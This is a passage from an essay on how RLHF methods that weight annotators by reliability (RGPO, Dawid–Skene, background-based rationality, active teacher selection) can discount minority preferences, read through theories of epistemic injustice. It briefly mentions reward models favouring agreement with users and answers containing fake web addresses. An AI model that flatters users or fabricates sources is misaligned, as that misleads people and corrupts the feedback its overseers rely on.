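where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and λ, set to 1 by default, controls how steeply the multiplier rises. Taken at face value, the formula gives an even split a multiplier of 0.50 and a unanimous vote 0.88. The appendix also mentions normalising the result to run from 0 to 1, which might widen that gap.

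Low reliability reduces a person's influence much more on the choice of label than on the multiplier. The label depends on the confusion matrices through the rule of multiplied odds, while the multiplier is proportional to q. Compared with someone whose q is 0.9, someone whose q is 0.58 has nearly two thirds as much influence on the multiplier but only about a seventh as much on the label.

### What the experiments found

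Huang and colleagues trained two fairly small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using only the helpfulness ratings from two public datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them experts in the subject, with four answers to each comparison. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't record who gave which answer, so the researchers treated each position in the list of answers as an annotator, with "annotator 0" being whoever came first. They found systematic differences between the positions, but a position's score doesn't measure any one person's reliability.

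They added RGPO to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two of its variants, and measured how often the trained models beat older versions of GPT-4 on two benchmarks. Of the 36 results, 32 improved, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. The four that got worse all involved Qwen. Most gains were modest. For example, with DPO on MultiPref, Llama's win rate on the harder benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The biggest gains came with a variant called SimPO, which had done very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO.

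The method inferred far more ties than a simple average of the votes did, 29% against 12% on MultiPref and 32% against 12% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that RGPO identifies ambiguous comparisons that averaging would have forced into a label. That may be right, but the extra ties also left RGPO models with about a fifth fewer comparisons to train on, which makes the gains harder to interpret. RGPO did beat the one simpler filter they tested, which removed answers that annotators had marked as unsure or guesses, but that filter removed only 4% of answers. They did not test dropping an equal number of comparisons by a plain rule, such as removing those with close votes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from estimating annotators' reliability.

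When RGPO treats a dispute as a tie, it drops the comparison, so the model learns neither the majority's answer nor the minority's. But it does not drop every even split. In one example from the appendix, four annotators compared two lists of tips for keeping food warm and split 2–2. RGPO still picked a winner, although it gave the comparison little weight. Because the votes were even, the choice must have come from what the model had inferred elsewhere, including how reliable each of the four annotators was.

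On MultiPref, the average reliability score was 0.65 and most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, but a few annotators scored below 0.4. Someone who picked among the three options at random would average about 0.33. Huang and colleagues found that the very low scores came mainly from people who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. These people were in credibility deficit, or at least there was very little evidence that they were unreliable. Statisticians often guard against this by pulling scores based on little data towards the average, but the published formulas include no such correction. The method as described therefore risks treating newcomers as unreliable merely because they have labelled few comparisons.

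The paper does not break the scores down by nationality, language, age or sex, and neither do its appendices, which cover training settings, annotators' stated confidence, running times and sample comparisons. It also does not compare the experts' scores with the other annotators', which would have helped to check whether q measures competence. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published results whether RGPO discounts any group's values, since the benchmarks' win rates against GPT-4 do not show whose preferences the model has stopped following.

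*RA-DPO* (2026), a method for training models to detect sexism, also uses agreement to set weights, but it weights texts rather than people. For each text, the label chosen by most annotators becomes the preferred answer and the opposite label becomes the rejected one. A text's reliability score combines three terms, including the model's own confidence and the share of annotators who chose the majority label. In the weighted version of the training data, texts on which at least five sixths of the annotators agreed appear twice. If five of six annotators see nothing sexist in a remark and the sixth does, the data therefore includes her label twice as the rejected answer. She may have been careless or may have recognised an insult that the others missed.

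### Agreement weights in the ten-person example

In the ten-person example, everyone reports their wishes with 90% accuracy, but the three members of group B want the opposite of what the seven in group A want in 40 of the 100 comparisons.

The first guess at the truth is a majority vote, with ties settled by a coin toss. On the disputed comparisons, it favours group A's answer about 93% of the time. Members of group A match this guess about 89% of the time, and members of group B about 61%. The second guess uses those scores and follows group A even more closely. By the next round, the scores have reached about 90% and 58%, where they stay. Group B also scored 58% earlier, when its marks were compared with group A's preferences, but this time nobody named group A as the standard.

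Each member of group A therefore has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and each member of group B has a weight of ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32. Group B makes up 30% of the people but holds only about 6% of the total weight:

(3 × 0.32) / (7 × 2.20 + 3 × 0.32) ≈ 0.06

Group B influences the labels even less than the 6% figure suggests. Its three members have a combined weight of 0.97, less than half that of one member of group A. If only those three and one member of group A answered a comparison, and all three disagreed with the group A member, the method would still assign a 77% probability to the group A member being right. When all ten annotators answer, group B can never reverse group A's majority, because group A has an odd number of members and so always has a majority of at least one vote.

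For this small group, though, outcomes change less than the weights do. Group A already wins most disputed comparisons under an equal vote because it has more people. Group B gets its preferred answer on about 2.7 of the 40 with equal weights, mostly because members of group A made mistakes, and on about 0.1 with Dawid–Skene weights. The difference is greater for a system that trains on every answer in proportion to its weight. Dawid–Skene weighting raises the share of marks favouring group A's answer on disputed comparisons from 66% to 85%, so a substantial minority view looks more like occasional error.

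The penalty grows with the share of comparisons that the groups dispute:

| Share of disputed comparisons | Group B's apparent accuracy | Weight of each member of group B | Group B's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 30% |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 17% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 | Negative |

At 50%, the method gives group B's answers zero weight, as if its members chose at random. Beyond 50%, the weight is negative, so the method treats a group B member's choice of one answer as evidence for the other, even on comparisons where both groups want the same thing.

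RGPO's consistency score is gentler. If q is 0.9 for group A and 0.58 for group B, group B's share falls from 30% to 22%. Because q can't be negative, this part of the method never counts an answer as a vote for its opposite. But discounting the dissenters makes a dispute look more like agreement. If everyone marks what they prefer on a disputed comparison, the vote is 7–3. When all annotators count equally, the consistency score is 0.12 and the multiplier is 0.56. Weighting by q raises them to 0.25 and 0.62, so the model trains a little harder on the answer that group B rejected. The multiplier for a unanimous comparison is still 0.88, so RGPO trains less hard on disputed answers than on agreed ones, whereas ordinary DPO treats both equally. A minority may consider that an improvement, even though RGPO gives its members less weight.

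### Whether there can be injustice without a prejudiced hearer

Nobody in this example dislikes group B. The method's only inputs are answers and labels showing which answers came from the same person, so it has no information about anyone's identity, unlike a method that predicts reliability from people's backgrounds. If testimonial injustice requires identity prejudice, as it does for Fricker, then group B seems to have suffered a credibility deficit but not a testimonial injustice. The developer resembles the philosopher who mistook a medical ethicist for a medic because a website misled her.

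There is a case for calling the discount mere error rather than testimonial injustice. It depends on how many people from each group are in the pool, not on their standing in society, whereas racial prejudice keeps the same target when the numbers change. If the pool had seven members of group B and three of group A, the method would discount group A. More of the InstructGPT labellers who answered OpenAI's survey were Southeast Asian than white. If the two groups had wanted different things, weighting by agreement could well have counted against the white labellers.

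One reply starts from Fricker's definition of prejudice, which includes resistance to counter-evidence. A learner that assumes a single set of true preferences resists counter-evidence in one respect, because group B's members can barely raise their score by reporting their wishes more carefully. If they raised their accuracy from 90% to 100%, their match with group A's preferences would rise only from 58% to 60%, and if more than half of the comparisons were disputed, it would fall. They could get a high score by marking what group A wants. But Fricker's definition also requires emotional investment, which the method lacks, so the reply shows only that the method resembles prejudice.

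In her chapter on testimonial injustice, Fricker recognises a kind of power that nobody in particular exercises. Her example is a social group that tends not to vote, for complicated social reasons, although no person or institution is keeping its members away. She calls such power purely structural and says that the group's interests become politically expendable. This describes group B's position fairly well, except that its members did answer and the procedure set their answers aside. In 2007 Fricker did not count such cases as testimonial injustice, though she has since accepted a structural kind.

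Anderson would look at the procedure. Two of her three sources of unfair credibility deficits bear on agreement weights. One is unequal access to markers of credibility. Agreement is such a marker, like the well-drafted letters in the complaints office, and someone who belongs to a large group gets it simply because there are many others like her. The other is the shared reality bias against outsiders. The formula has the same effect even if no annotator has this bias, because people with the same outlook raise one another's weights. Anderson's account still applies in that case, since it doesn't require any individual to be at fault.

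A broader structural view comes from critical race theory, which studies racism mainly as the work of institutions and systems. Gonzales Rose (2024), in *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice*, contrasts this view with one that looks for bias between individuals and treats unequal results as a fault in an otherwise fair system. On the critical view, the system was built to produce unequal results. That is hard to say of the Dawid–Skene method, which came out of efforts to clean up medical records. The argument is stronger against a developer who knows that the method silences a minority and keeps using it because the product sells well to the majority.

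Structural accounts still have to explain why a group's low score is unfair and not just unlucky. In the complaints office, the explanation is that some people had poor schooling, an injustice that came before the rule. Group B may be small only by chance, if seven people from one region and three from another happened to answer an advertisement. But if there are only three because an earlier screening test rejected most applicants like them, or because a hiring platform excluded their country on weak evidence, the agreement score adds to an earlier exclusion. Two groups with identical scores could therefore have different grounds for complaint, and telling them apart requires knowing how the developer assembled the pool.

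Prejudice can also enter when people interpret the scores. A developer who finds that one group scores 58% might look for an explanation, or might accept the figure because it matches what they already thought of that group. In the second case the developer is a prejudiced hearer, and Fricker's definition applies in its original form. A fair test is whether the developer would have accepted the same score for people like themselves.

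On balance, what the formula does by itself is an error. But the error is predictable and always affects whoever is outnumbered, and a developer could check for it by fitting separate values for each group. A developer who never checks can't easily excuse it as bad luck. Fricker would say that such carelessness makes someone a bad inquirer but not unjust. Anderson's account seems more useful here because it lets group B object to the procedure without proving anything about the developer's character.

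### Whether one person's excess is another's deficit

So far group A's score has been accurate, and group B's has been too low. Suppose instead that the learner scores group B correctly, at 90%, but overrates group A at 99%. Each group B member's weight stays at 2.20, while each group A member's weight rises from 2.20 to 4.60. Group B's share of the total drops from 30% to 17%, although the learner hasn't lowered its members' scores.

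Fricker would deny that group B has suffered a testimonial injustice, since in her view credibility is not finite. The harms she considers from excess credibility fall on the person who receives it. A family doctor may find it a burden that his patients think he knows more than he does. A man from a ruling elite, whom everybody has flattered since childhood, may grow too arrogant to learn. Fricker allows that this man has probably suffered a testimonial injustice, but only a cumulative one, since no single moment of excess credibility wrongs him enough to count as one.

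José Medina disagrees in *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice* (2011). He accepts that credibility isn't scarce in the way food can be, but holds that it is "comparative and contrastive", so trusting some people more than they deserve means treating others as less worthy of trust by comparison. As Gonzales Rose reports, Medina returns to the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird* and points out that the court gives Mayella Ewell more credibility than it gives Tom Robinson, who loses credibility partly because she gains it.

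Gonzales Rose adds that a trial artificially limits credibility, because jurors have to decide which of two conflicting stories to believe. Overrating a prosecution witness then harms the defendant, a harm she calls transferred epistemic harm. Fricker nearly grants this when she describes Robinson's trial as "a zero-sum contest" between his word and Mayella's. She claimed only that credibility is not usually finite, and a trial may be an exception.

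In RGPO, the score q behaves as Fricker says credibility does: raising it for one annotator doesn't change anyone else's, and in principle all of them could score 1. The shares w for a comparison must add up to 1, so raising one person's share lowers somebody else's, as Medina says of credibility. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which of these quantities should be called "credibility". But an annotator affects the consistency score only through her share, and the choice of label likewise depends on how her weight compares with those on the other side. So Medina better describes how annotators gain and lose influence in RGPO.

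Fricker can answer that the learner's mistake in the changed example is overrating group A, which her rule of matching credibility to evidence forbids. If the learner corrects group A's score, group B's share returns to 30% without anyone having to consider fair shares. This works as a remedy, but it is less good at identifying who has a complaint, because a check for scores that are too low would find nothing wrong with group B's. Jennifer Lackey, in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018), goes further and argues that hearers can match credibility to evidence and still distribute credibility unjustly.

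Other philosophers have sided with Medina for different reasons. *The Expansionist View of Systematic Testimonial Injustice* argues that a credibility excess can itself be a systematic injustice once its long-term effects are counted. Luzzi discusses critics who deny that testimonial injustice requires a credibility deficit. In one of their cases, a speaker has to speak for her whole social group against her will. She may receive too much credibility on that subject and still have a grievance. The same could be true of the only annotator from some country, if a developer treats her answers as representing everyone there.

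Dyck (2025), in *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice*, tested the effect of excess credibility in a computer simulation. Researchers chose repeatedly between two treatments, one slightly better than the other, and shared their results. Every researcher reported results correctly 85% of the time. Members of a dominant group trusted one another's reports at rates of up to 100%. Trust between all other pairs of researchers was set at the correct 85%, so no one received too little credibility.

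The whole community settled on the better treatment less often than in runs where everyone had the correct trust. When it did succeed, the dominant group became confident of the truth sooner, because its members reacted more strongly to the same evidence. The gap in average confidence was small, but it appeared under every setting Dyck compared. He concludes that the excess trust was an injustice to the other group, which fell behind even though everyone rated its members correctly.

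Dyck's researchers were looking for a fact, and each kept separate beliefs. People whose answers train a single model share its conclusions about what is preferable, so an outvoted group not only learns the result later but has to use a system built on other people's preferences. If the developer instead fits each person's preferences separately, with no pooling, overrating one annotator makes the system too sure of what she wants but doesn't affect anyone else's results.

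## Predicting a person's reliability from their background

The Dawid–Skene method cannot score an annotator's reliability until she has answered some questions. A developer who wants a score sooner can predict it from facts about her, such as her age, religion and country. If people with her background have tended to choose answers that the reward model scores low, the learner gives her answers less weight from the start. This is closer to Fricker's cases than scoring by agreement is, because social identity is one of the inputs.

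### How the model works

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, train a reward model this way. They start from the choice formula with a β for each annotator, and replace β with a function of her profile, x:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β(x)(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

The scores r are the same for everybody. Only β(x), which they call rationality, differs between people, and two people with the same profile always get the same value. In their experiment with language models, β(x) is a sum:

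β(x) = x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + …

Each x is one item in the profile, usually 1 if the person belongs to a category and 0 if she doesn't. Each γ is the amount that belonging to the category adds to or subtracts from her reliability. The first item has no γ, which fixes the scale. Otherwise the learner could double every β, halve every score and predict the same choices.

A positive β(x) means that people with profile x tend to choose the higher-scoring answer. Liu and colleagues interpret a β of zero or less as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". Because everyone shares the same r, that interpretation also applies to people who simply want something different.

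The learner has to estimate the scores and the γ values together. With either one held fixed, finding the other is a well-behaved problem, in which small steps towards a better fit cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Finding both at once is harder, so the procedure alternates:

1. Start with a guess for both.
2. Hold the γ values fixed and adjust the scores slightly, so that the annotators' choices become more probable.
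3. Hold the scores fixed and adjust the γ values in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the data and the number of rounds grow, if the first guesses are close enough and some technical conditions hold. They also derive confidence intervals for the scores and for each γ. But the proof assumes that everyone shares one true set of scores. If two groups want different things, the procedure can still converge and give narrow intervals, but the γ for the smaller group may no longer measure how well its members report.

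### What the experiments found

The researchers used the PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored several answers. They paired the answers from the first exchange of each conversation and counted the higher-scored one in each pair as preferred, which gave 42,306 comparisons. The profiles covered gender, age, education, employment, marital status, fluency in English, religion, location, ethnicity, familiarity with language models and direct use of them.

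The paper reports a selection of the γ values, including these:

| Characteristic | Change in β |
|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 |
| Located in the United States | +0.158 |
| Never married | +0.130 |
| Male | +0.053 |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 |
| Religion: "other" | −0.035 |
| Education: "other" | −0.050 |
| Unsure whether they use language models directly | −0.079 |

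Each figure is relative to a baseline group, which the main text does not name. The differences are modest individually but larger in combination. Suppose the baseline β is 1 and two answers differ in score by 1, so that a baseline annotator picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. A never-married American aged 55 to 64 who is somewhat familiar with language models has a β of 1.77 and picks it 85% of the time. Someone with all three of the negative characteristics in the table has a β of 0.84 and picks it 70% of the time. The learner gives the first person's choices about twice the weight of the second's.

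Liu and colleagues take the figure for English to show that better language skills make people's judgements more reliable. That is plausible, but never having married has about 14 times as large an effect, and it is hard to see why marriage would make people worse at knowing which answer they prefer. Married and unmarried people may want different things. They may also ask about different things, and a group that raises contentious subjects could look less reliable than one that asks for recipes. A group that finds most answers about equally good will also look noisy, because the pairs record only which answer got the higher score. The coefficients cannot distinguish these explanations from bad reporting.

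The confidence intervals for the γ values are very narrow, for instance 0.149 to 0.167 for the United States. They depend on treating the 42,306 comparisons as independent, but each person supplied about 28 on average. The number of people matters more than the number of comparisons for studying how people with different backgrounds behave, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The other experiments test the confidence intervals. In simulations where the researchers knew the true values, the 95% intervals contained them about 95% of the time. With real language models, the researchers generated up to 128 answers to each request and compared the usual method of choosing the answer with the highest score with a more cautious one, choosing the answer whose score has the highest lower confidence limit. A separate reward model rated the cautious choices higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, though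 by about 3% at most. Both methods used the same learned scores, so the result doesn't show whether predicting reliability from background helped. The main text includes no comparison on PRISM with a model that gives everyone the same β.

The main text does not discuss fairness either. Its stated aim is a single unified reward model, which it contrasts with work that gives each annotator a separate model. Two of the three researchers also wrote the 2026 survey of RLHF, in which Liu and colleagues warn that a single reward can systematically favour majority groups. They call the variation among PRISM's users a scientific signal rather than a nuisance. In one of the personalised models the survey covers, information about the annotator changes the scores themselves. A developer who has people's profiles could therefore use them to predict what people want, instead of how well they report it.

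### A newcomer in the ten-person example

Suppose the profile records only which group a person belongs to, and the learner always scores group A's preferred answer one point higher than the other. Solving σ(β) = 0.90 for group A and σ(β) = 0.58 for group B gives β values of 2.20 and 0.32, the same as the Dawid–Skene weights.

A learner that can also change the gaps between scores fits the choices best by narrowing the gaps on the disputed comparisons. This raises group B's β from about 15% of group A's to about 30%, but the learner still scores group A's answer higher on those comparisons.

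Now an eleventh person joins, from group B. Her β is 0.32 before she has answered anything. A new member of group A starts with 2.20, nearly seven times as much, even if he clicks at random, because the rest of his group has been careful. In Liu and colleagues' model, neither newcomer ever gets a β of their own, and their answers can only shift the figure for everyone with the same profile.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that Fricker regards credibility judgements as a type of perception, and prejudicial stereotypes as distorted images of social types. A hearer influenced by such an image sees the speaker as unreliable without first reasoning about what she says. The value learner uses an average rather than an image, but it also estimates a newcomer's reliability before the newcomer has spoken.

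Like a Dawid–Skene weight, the starting figure can be negative if the groups disagree on more than half of the comparisons. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes methods that detect people who systematically reverse their answers and correct for it. One of them, Crowd-BT, is meant to catch malicious annotators. A learner with a negative figure for group B would reverse the newcomer's first answer in the same way, even though she neither lied nor made a mistake.

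### Which newcomers can escape the group's figure

A more careful learner would use the group's figure as a first guess and revise it using the newcomer's own answers. Suppose it starts from the assumption that her answers match its scores either 90% or 58% of the time. Because she belongs to group B, its initial odds are 9 to 1 against the higher figure.

Each match multiplies the odds in her favour by 0.90/0.58, or 1.55. Each mismatch multiplies them by 0.10/0.42, or 0.24, so one mismatch cancels out about three matches.

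Some newcomers in group B may in fact share group A's values. Such a person matches on 90% of comparisons, and each answer raises the logarithm of her odds by this much on average:

0.9 × ln(1.55) + 0.1 × ln(0.24) ≈ 0.25

She starts ln(9) = 2.20 behind in log-odds, so it takes about nine answers to bring her to even odds, or five if they all match. Until then the learner underrates her, giving her first answer a weight of about 0.46 when her accuracy warrants 2.20.

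A newcomer who wants what the rest of group B wants matches on only 58% of comparisons, even though she reports her own values with 90% accuracy. For her the average change is negative:

0.58 × ln(1.55) + 0.42 × ln(0.24) ≈ −0.35

The table shows the odds if each newcomer matches at exactly her average rate:

| Answers given | Newcomer with group A's values | Newcomer with group B's values |
|---|---|---|
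| 0 | 9 to 1 against | 9 to 1 against |
| 9 | About even | About 200 to 1 against |
| 18 | About 10 to 1 in favour | About 4,700 to 1 against |

The learner wrongly assumes that the newcomer with group A's values is typical of her group, and more answers from her correct this mistake. The newcomer with group B's values is typical of her group, and the learner predicts her matches correctly, but it wrongly treats a low rate of matches as a sign of bad reporting. It scores each of her sincere answers on the disputed comparisons as an error, so more answers only make it more confident that she reports badly.

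### Whether a discount that fits the data can be unjust

Suppose both groups want the same things, but the answers are in group B's second language and its members often misread them, so the group's figure does measure error.

One can then argue from accuracy that the developer should use the figure. The developer knows only a newcomer's group, and people in that group make more mistakes. Fricker's standard of accuracy, which permits reliable stereotypes, seems to require a lower β. Ignoring the figure would also make the learner worse at finding out what people want, including the members of group B, because it would more often take their misreadings for their wishes.

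However, accuracy may not settle the moral question. In *Epistemology of prejudice and stereotypes*, Shevchenko (2025) disputes the view that stereotypes are inherently false, but he separates their status as knowledge from their moral evaluation. He says stereotypes save mental effort and also serve to legitimise social arrangements. A true generalisation could also legitimise such arrangements.

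Maitra (2010) points out in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that resistance to counter-evidence matters most in Fricker's definition of prejudice. Even a true stereotype can therefore be prejudicial if the person who holds it would have kept it had the evidence been different. The fitted γ values do fairly well on this test, since different choices would have produced different values. The people who decide whether to use these values may do worse. For example, a developer might accept the negative coefficient for "other" religions without question but dismiss the positive one for never having married as a fluke.

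Maitra also doubts that hearers always owe speakers an accurate judgement. In her example, Zara deletes an article while reading the news online because its writer calls himself a committed supporter of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement. Zara knows little about the movement, and the writer is trustworthy. Maitra thinks Zara may be harming herself but does the writer no injustice, because she never owed him a fair assessment. The jurors in Tom Robinson's trial did owe him one, since they had accepted a role that required it. Maitra says another possible explanation is that Robinson had far more at stake than the writer.

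A developer's position is closer to the jurors' than to Zara's. The developer asked the annotator for her view and will use it to build a system that she and people like her may have to live with. The annotator has much less at stake than Robinson, but her whole group may have a lot at stake if the learner discounts all of them. Maitra adds that the jurors would have wronged Robinson even if they had stopped listening out of laziness. If developers have a similar duty to annotators, they too can breach it without being prejudiced.

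Another objection to the discount is that a hearer owes it to each person to judge her on her own record, even if the figure is accurate and nobody is prejudiced. A newcomer from group B who reads the second language perfectly has her reports given less weight because of other people's misreadings, and she could have done nothing beforehand to avoid it. Similarly, courts do not convict a defendant because people with his background commit a crime more often than others, however accurate the figures are.

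A personal record is also a statistic, as a defender of the discount can reply, because it predicts someone's next answers from her earlier ones. But unlike her age or where she grew up, the record consists of things she did, and she can improve it by taking more care. The reply is more convincing when the developer has no personal record to go on and has to decide now.

In annotation, the developer can usually collect a batch of comparisons before deciding how to weight them. In the example, nine answers were enough to undo odds of 9 to 1. PRISM's annotators supplied about 28 comparisons each, though comparisons from the same exchange overlap and so give the learner less information than 28 separate ones would. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* presents a method that learns each crowdworker's competence and the scores together from the comparisons. So a developer can often judge people individually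 with little extra effort. Background is most useful for people who answer only a few questions, and a learner can give it less weight as their answers come in.

### When the figure measures disagreement

In the original ten-person example, group B's members make no more mistakes than group A's. They agree with the learner's scores 58% of the time because they want different things. The argument from accuracy then fails by its own standard, because the claim that would justify a discount, that group B's members report their preferences badly, is inaccurate. Fricker's rule of matching credibility to the evidence therefore counts against the low β, at least for a developer who has evidence that the groups disagree.

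Judging newcomers as individuals helps only some of them. A newcomer who shares group A's values benefits, because her own record soon outweighs her group's figure. Individual judgement makes things worse for a newcomer with group B's values, because her own record counts against her. She needs the learner to judge her by what she herself wants, and individual judgement doesn't do that as long as the learner compares her with one shared set of scores.

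Maitra's point about obligation still holds. If the developer owes annotators a fair assessment, it does so whether a low figure comes from misreading or from different values. Whether the charge of prejudice is justified still depends on the people involved. A developer who has seen that the disagreements cluster on certain subjects and still calls the figure "rationality" has less of an excuse than one who never suspected a pattern.

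Removing sensitive items from the profile would not solve the problem. If a developer drops religion and ethnicity but keeps location and education, those can act as proxies wherever they are correlated with the missing items. Even fluency in English, which is connected with competence, partly reflects where people grew up and so perhaps what they value. When the model has only one set of scores, any characteristic correlated with different values can get a low coefficient.

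A developer can also use background to protect a minority. Coyne considers a pool in which the majority and a minority have very different preferences. If the annotators' job is to extend the designers' judgement, he sees little reason to adjust for this. If their job is to supply evidence or exercise authority, the developer may have reason to weight answers by group membership. If the pool has too few people from some region, the developer could count each of them more heavily to give the region its proper share. The developer would use the same profiles as Liu and colleagues, but to decide how many people each annotator represents rather than how much to believe her.

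### Modelling what annotators know

Sometimes distrust does reflect a real limit in a person's knowledge or judgement. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, notes that reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length, or to whether it agrees with the user, and too little to whether it is correct. It attributes this largely to annotators who lack the knowledge or resources to judge an answer, or whose judgement is biased. The paper models their knowledge and judgement explicitly, adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula for how well a person's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

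For example, an annotator without medical training compares two answers about the safe dose of a drug. She wants the correct one but can't tell which it is, so she picks the one that sounds more confident. The learner can discount this choice without doubting what she says about her values, since the choice fails to serve them. Her lack of training is no reason to discount her preference for a blunt answer over a gentle one, because that preference requires no medical knowledge.

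A developer can distinguish the two cases by asking whether new information would give people a reason to change their answers. Someone who got a dose wrong would want to change her answer after learning the correct dose, but members of group B would normally have no reason to change theirs after learning which answers group A prefers on the 40 disputed comparisons.

This kind of distrust should therefore depend on the question as well as the person. A nurse may deserve more weight than a lawyer on drug doses and less on contracts, but β(x) gives each of them one value for all questions. Background can be a fair clue to knowledge when the connection is this direct, but it is a much weaker clue when the developer knows only someone's religion or marital status.

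A learner can also reinterpret a mistaken choice instead of discounting it. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling evaluators' beliefs about an AI system's behaviour, so that the learner can infer their values even from feedback based on false beliefs. If one of the Anthropic workers who preferred answers with fake web addresses believed the addresses were real, her choice is good evidence that she values sources. A learner with an accurate model of her beliefs could keep that evidence while rejecting the addresses. The paper also analyses when such feedback remains ambiguous, and proposes a way to rely less on modelling evaluators' beliefs precisely.

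## Choosing which people to ask

Human answers are expensive, and a developer who can afford only a few thousand wants the learner to learn as much as possible from each one. The Dawid–Skene method and prediction from background both weight answers that people have already given. A learner can also use reliability scores earlier, to decide whom to ask. Researchers call this teacher selection, where a teacher is anyone who answers the learner's questions. The learner may then stop asking a person with a low score anything, instead of only giving her answers less weight.

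A developer runs a screening test once, but teacher selection happens again for each question. Someone can pass the test and join the pool without ever being asked a question.

### Why a less reliable person can tell the learner more

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, study a learner that already knows everyone's β. It repeats four steps:

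1. Draw two items at random for comparison.
2. For each teacher, calculate how far the learner's beliefs about the items' value are likely to be from the truth after it hears her answer.
3. Ask the teacher for whom this expected error is smallest.
4. Update the beliefs, taking her β into account.

In a test on simulated restaurant recommendations, the learner had to estimate how much cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food mattered, and it could ask any of 21 simulated teachers with β values from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, it learned more accurately than both a learner that always asked the highest-β teacher and one that picked teachers at random. It started with high-β teachers and moved to lower-β ones as its estimates became more certain.

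A perfectly reliable teacher always picks the better restaurant, whether it is far better or only slightly better, so her answers show which one is better but not by how much. A teacher who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them when the two are close, so how often she is wrong indicates the size of the gap. The learner first needs to know which restaurant is better, and reliable teachers are best for that. Once it is fairly sure, it can learn more from people who make mistakes.

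Statisticians measure how much an answer reveals by its Fisher information. In the choice formula, one answer's information about the gap between two scores is

β²p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the person picks the higher-scoring answer. If each answer carries twice as much information, the learner needs half as many for the same precision. The β² favours reliable people, whose choices respond more sharply to a change in the gap. The p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as the choice becomes certain, because an answer that the learner could have predicted teaches it very little.

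In the ten-person example, the learner gives group A a β of 2.20 and group B a β of 0.32, because it compares everyone with group A's preferences. The information in one answer then depends on the gap:

| Gap between the scores | Group A picks the higher | Information from A | Group B picks the higher | Information from B | More informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.905 | 54% | 0.026 | A, by 35 times |
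| 1 | 90% | 0.434 | 58% | 0.025 | A, by 17 times |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.058 | 66% | 0.024 | A, by 2.5 times |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.007 | 72% | 0.021 | B, by 3 times |

The example has used a gap of 1 so far. At that gap, an answer from group A is worth about 17 times as much as one from group B, so if everyone charges the same, the learner never asks group B. Answers from the two groups are worth the same at a gap of about 2.4. At a gap of 3, the learner can predict group A's answers almost perfectly, so it does better by asking group B.

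Barnett and colleagues' result therefore doesn't guarantee that low-β people get questions. Barnett and colleagues also assume that all the teachers are reporting on the same values. They leave teachers with different tastes to future work, although people's tastes in restaurants obviously differ.

### When asking has a price

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty for asking. Its model, called a hidden utility bandit, is a variant of the bandit problem, in which a system chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. At each step, the system either takes an option, whose payoff stays hidden even afterwards, or accepts the penalty and asks a teacher which of two outcomes is better.

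In their main example, each day a system either recommends a conference to a PhD student or asks one of three professors which kinds of paper are more relevant to her. Their method, active teacher selection, simulates possible futures and picks the step with the highest expected benefit over time. In 20 versions of the problem, it earned more reward than methods that ask questions for a fixed period and then stop, which the researchers take to be the usual practice in RLHF. When they raised the penalty for asking, the system asked less and took longer to find the best conference.

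It also did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. However, one professor answered at random and another had a β of 0.01, which in the published example means picking the more relevant kind of paper at most about 52% of the time. Only one professor was much use for telling which papers were better, so choosing among ordinary annotators would probably help less.

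Unlike Barnett and colleagues, Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate β. The designer asks every teacher to compare the same two items, one of which is known to be better. If a teacher picks the worse item with probability P, her estimated β is ln(1/P − 1), on a scale common to all the teachers. In a simulation with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. Freedman and colleagues call this accurate, but it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is large for β values in this range.

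Group B's estimated β depends on which comparison the designer picks. If the two groups agree about the comparison, members of group B choose the "worse" answer 10% of the time and get a β of 2.20. If the groups disagree, members of group B choose it 90% of the time and get a β of −2.20.

Freedman and colleagues also simulate a trial of two COVID-19 vaccines, in which the teachers are tests rather than people:

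| Test | β | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | $1.20 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | $42 |
| RT-PCR test | 2.54 | $62 |

The system had to find the better vaccine while keeping infections down during the trial. Active teacher selection did both with few tests. A method that never tested and chose among the trial's options at random earned slightly more, probably because it avoided the cost of testing, but it never learned which vaccine was better. The fixed-period methods found the better vaccine but spent too much on tests.

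The method suits this problem because a patient either has the infection or doesn't, and a test can't be wronged by going unused. Annotators' preferences, by contrast, may have no single correct answer, and leaving an annotator out can wrong that person. Freedman and colleagues deliberately assume that all teachers share one set of values, and leave disagreements over values to social choice theory, which studies how to combine different people's preferences.

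### Choosing the question and the person together

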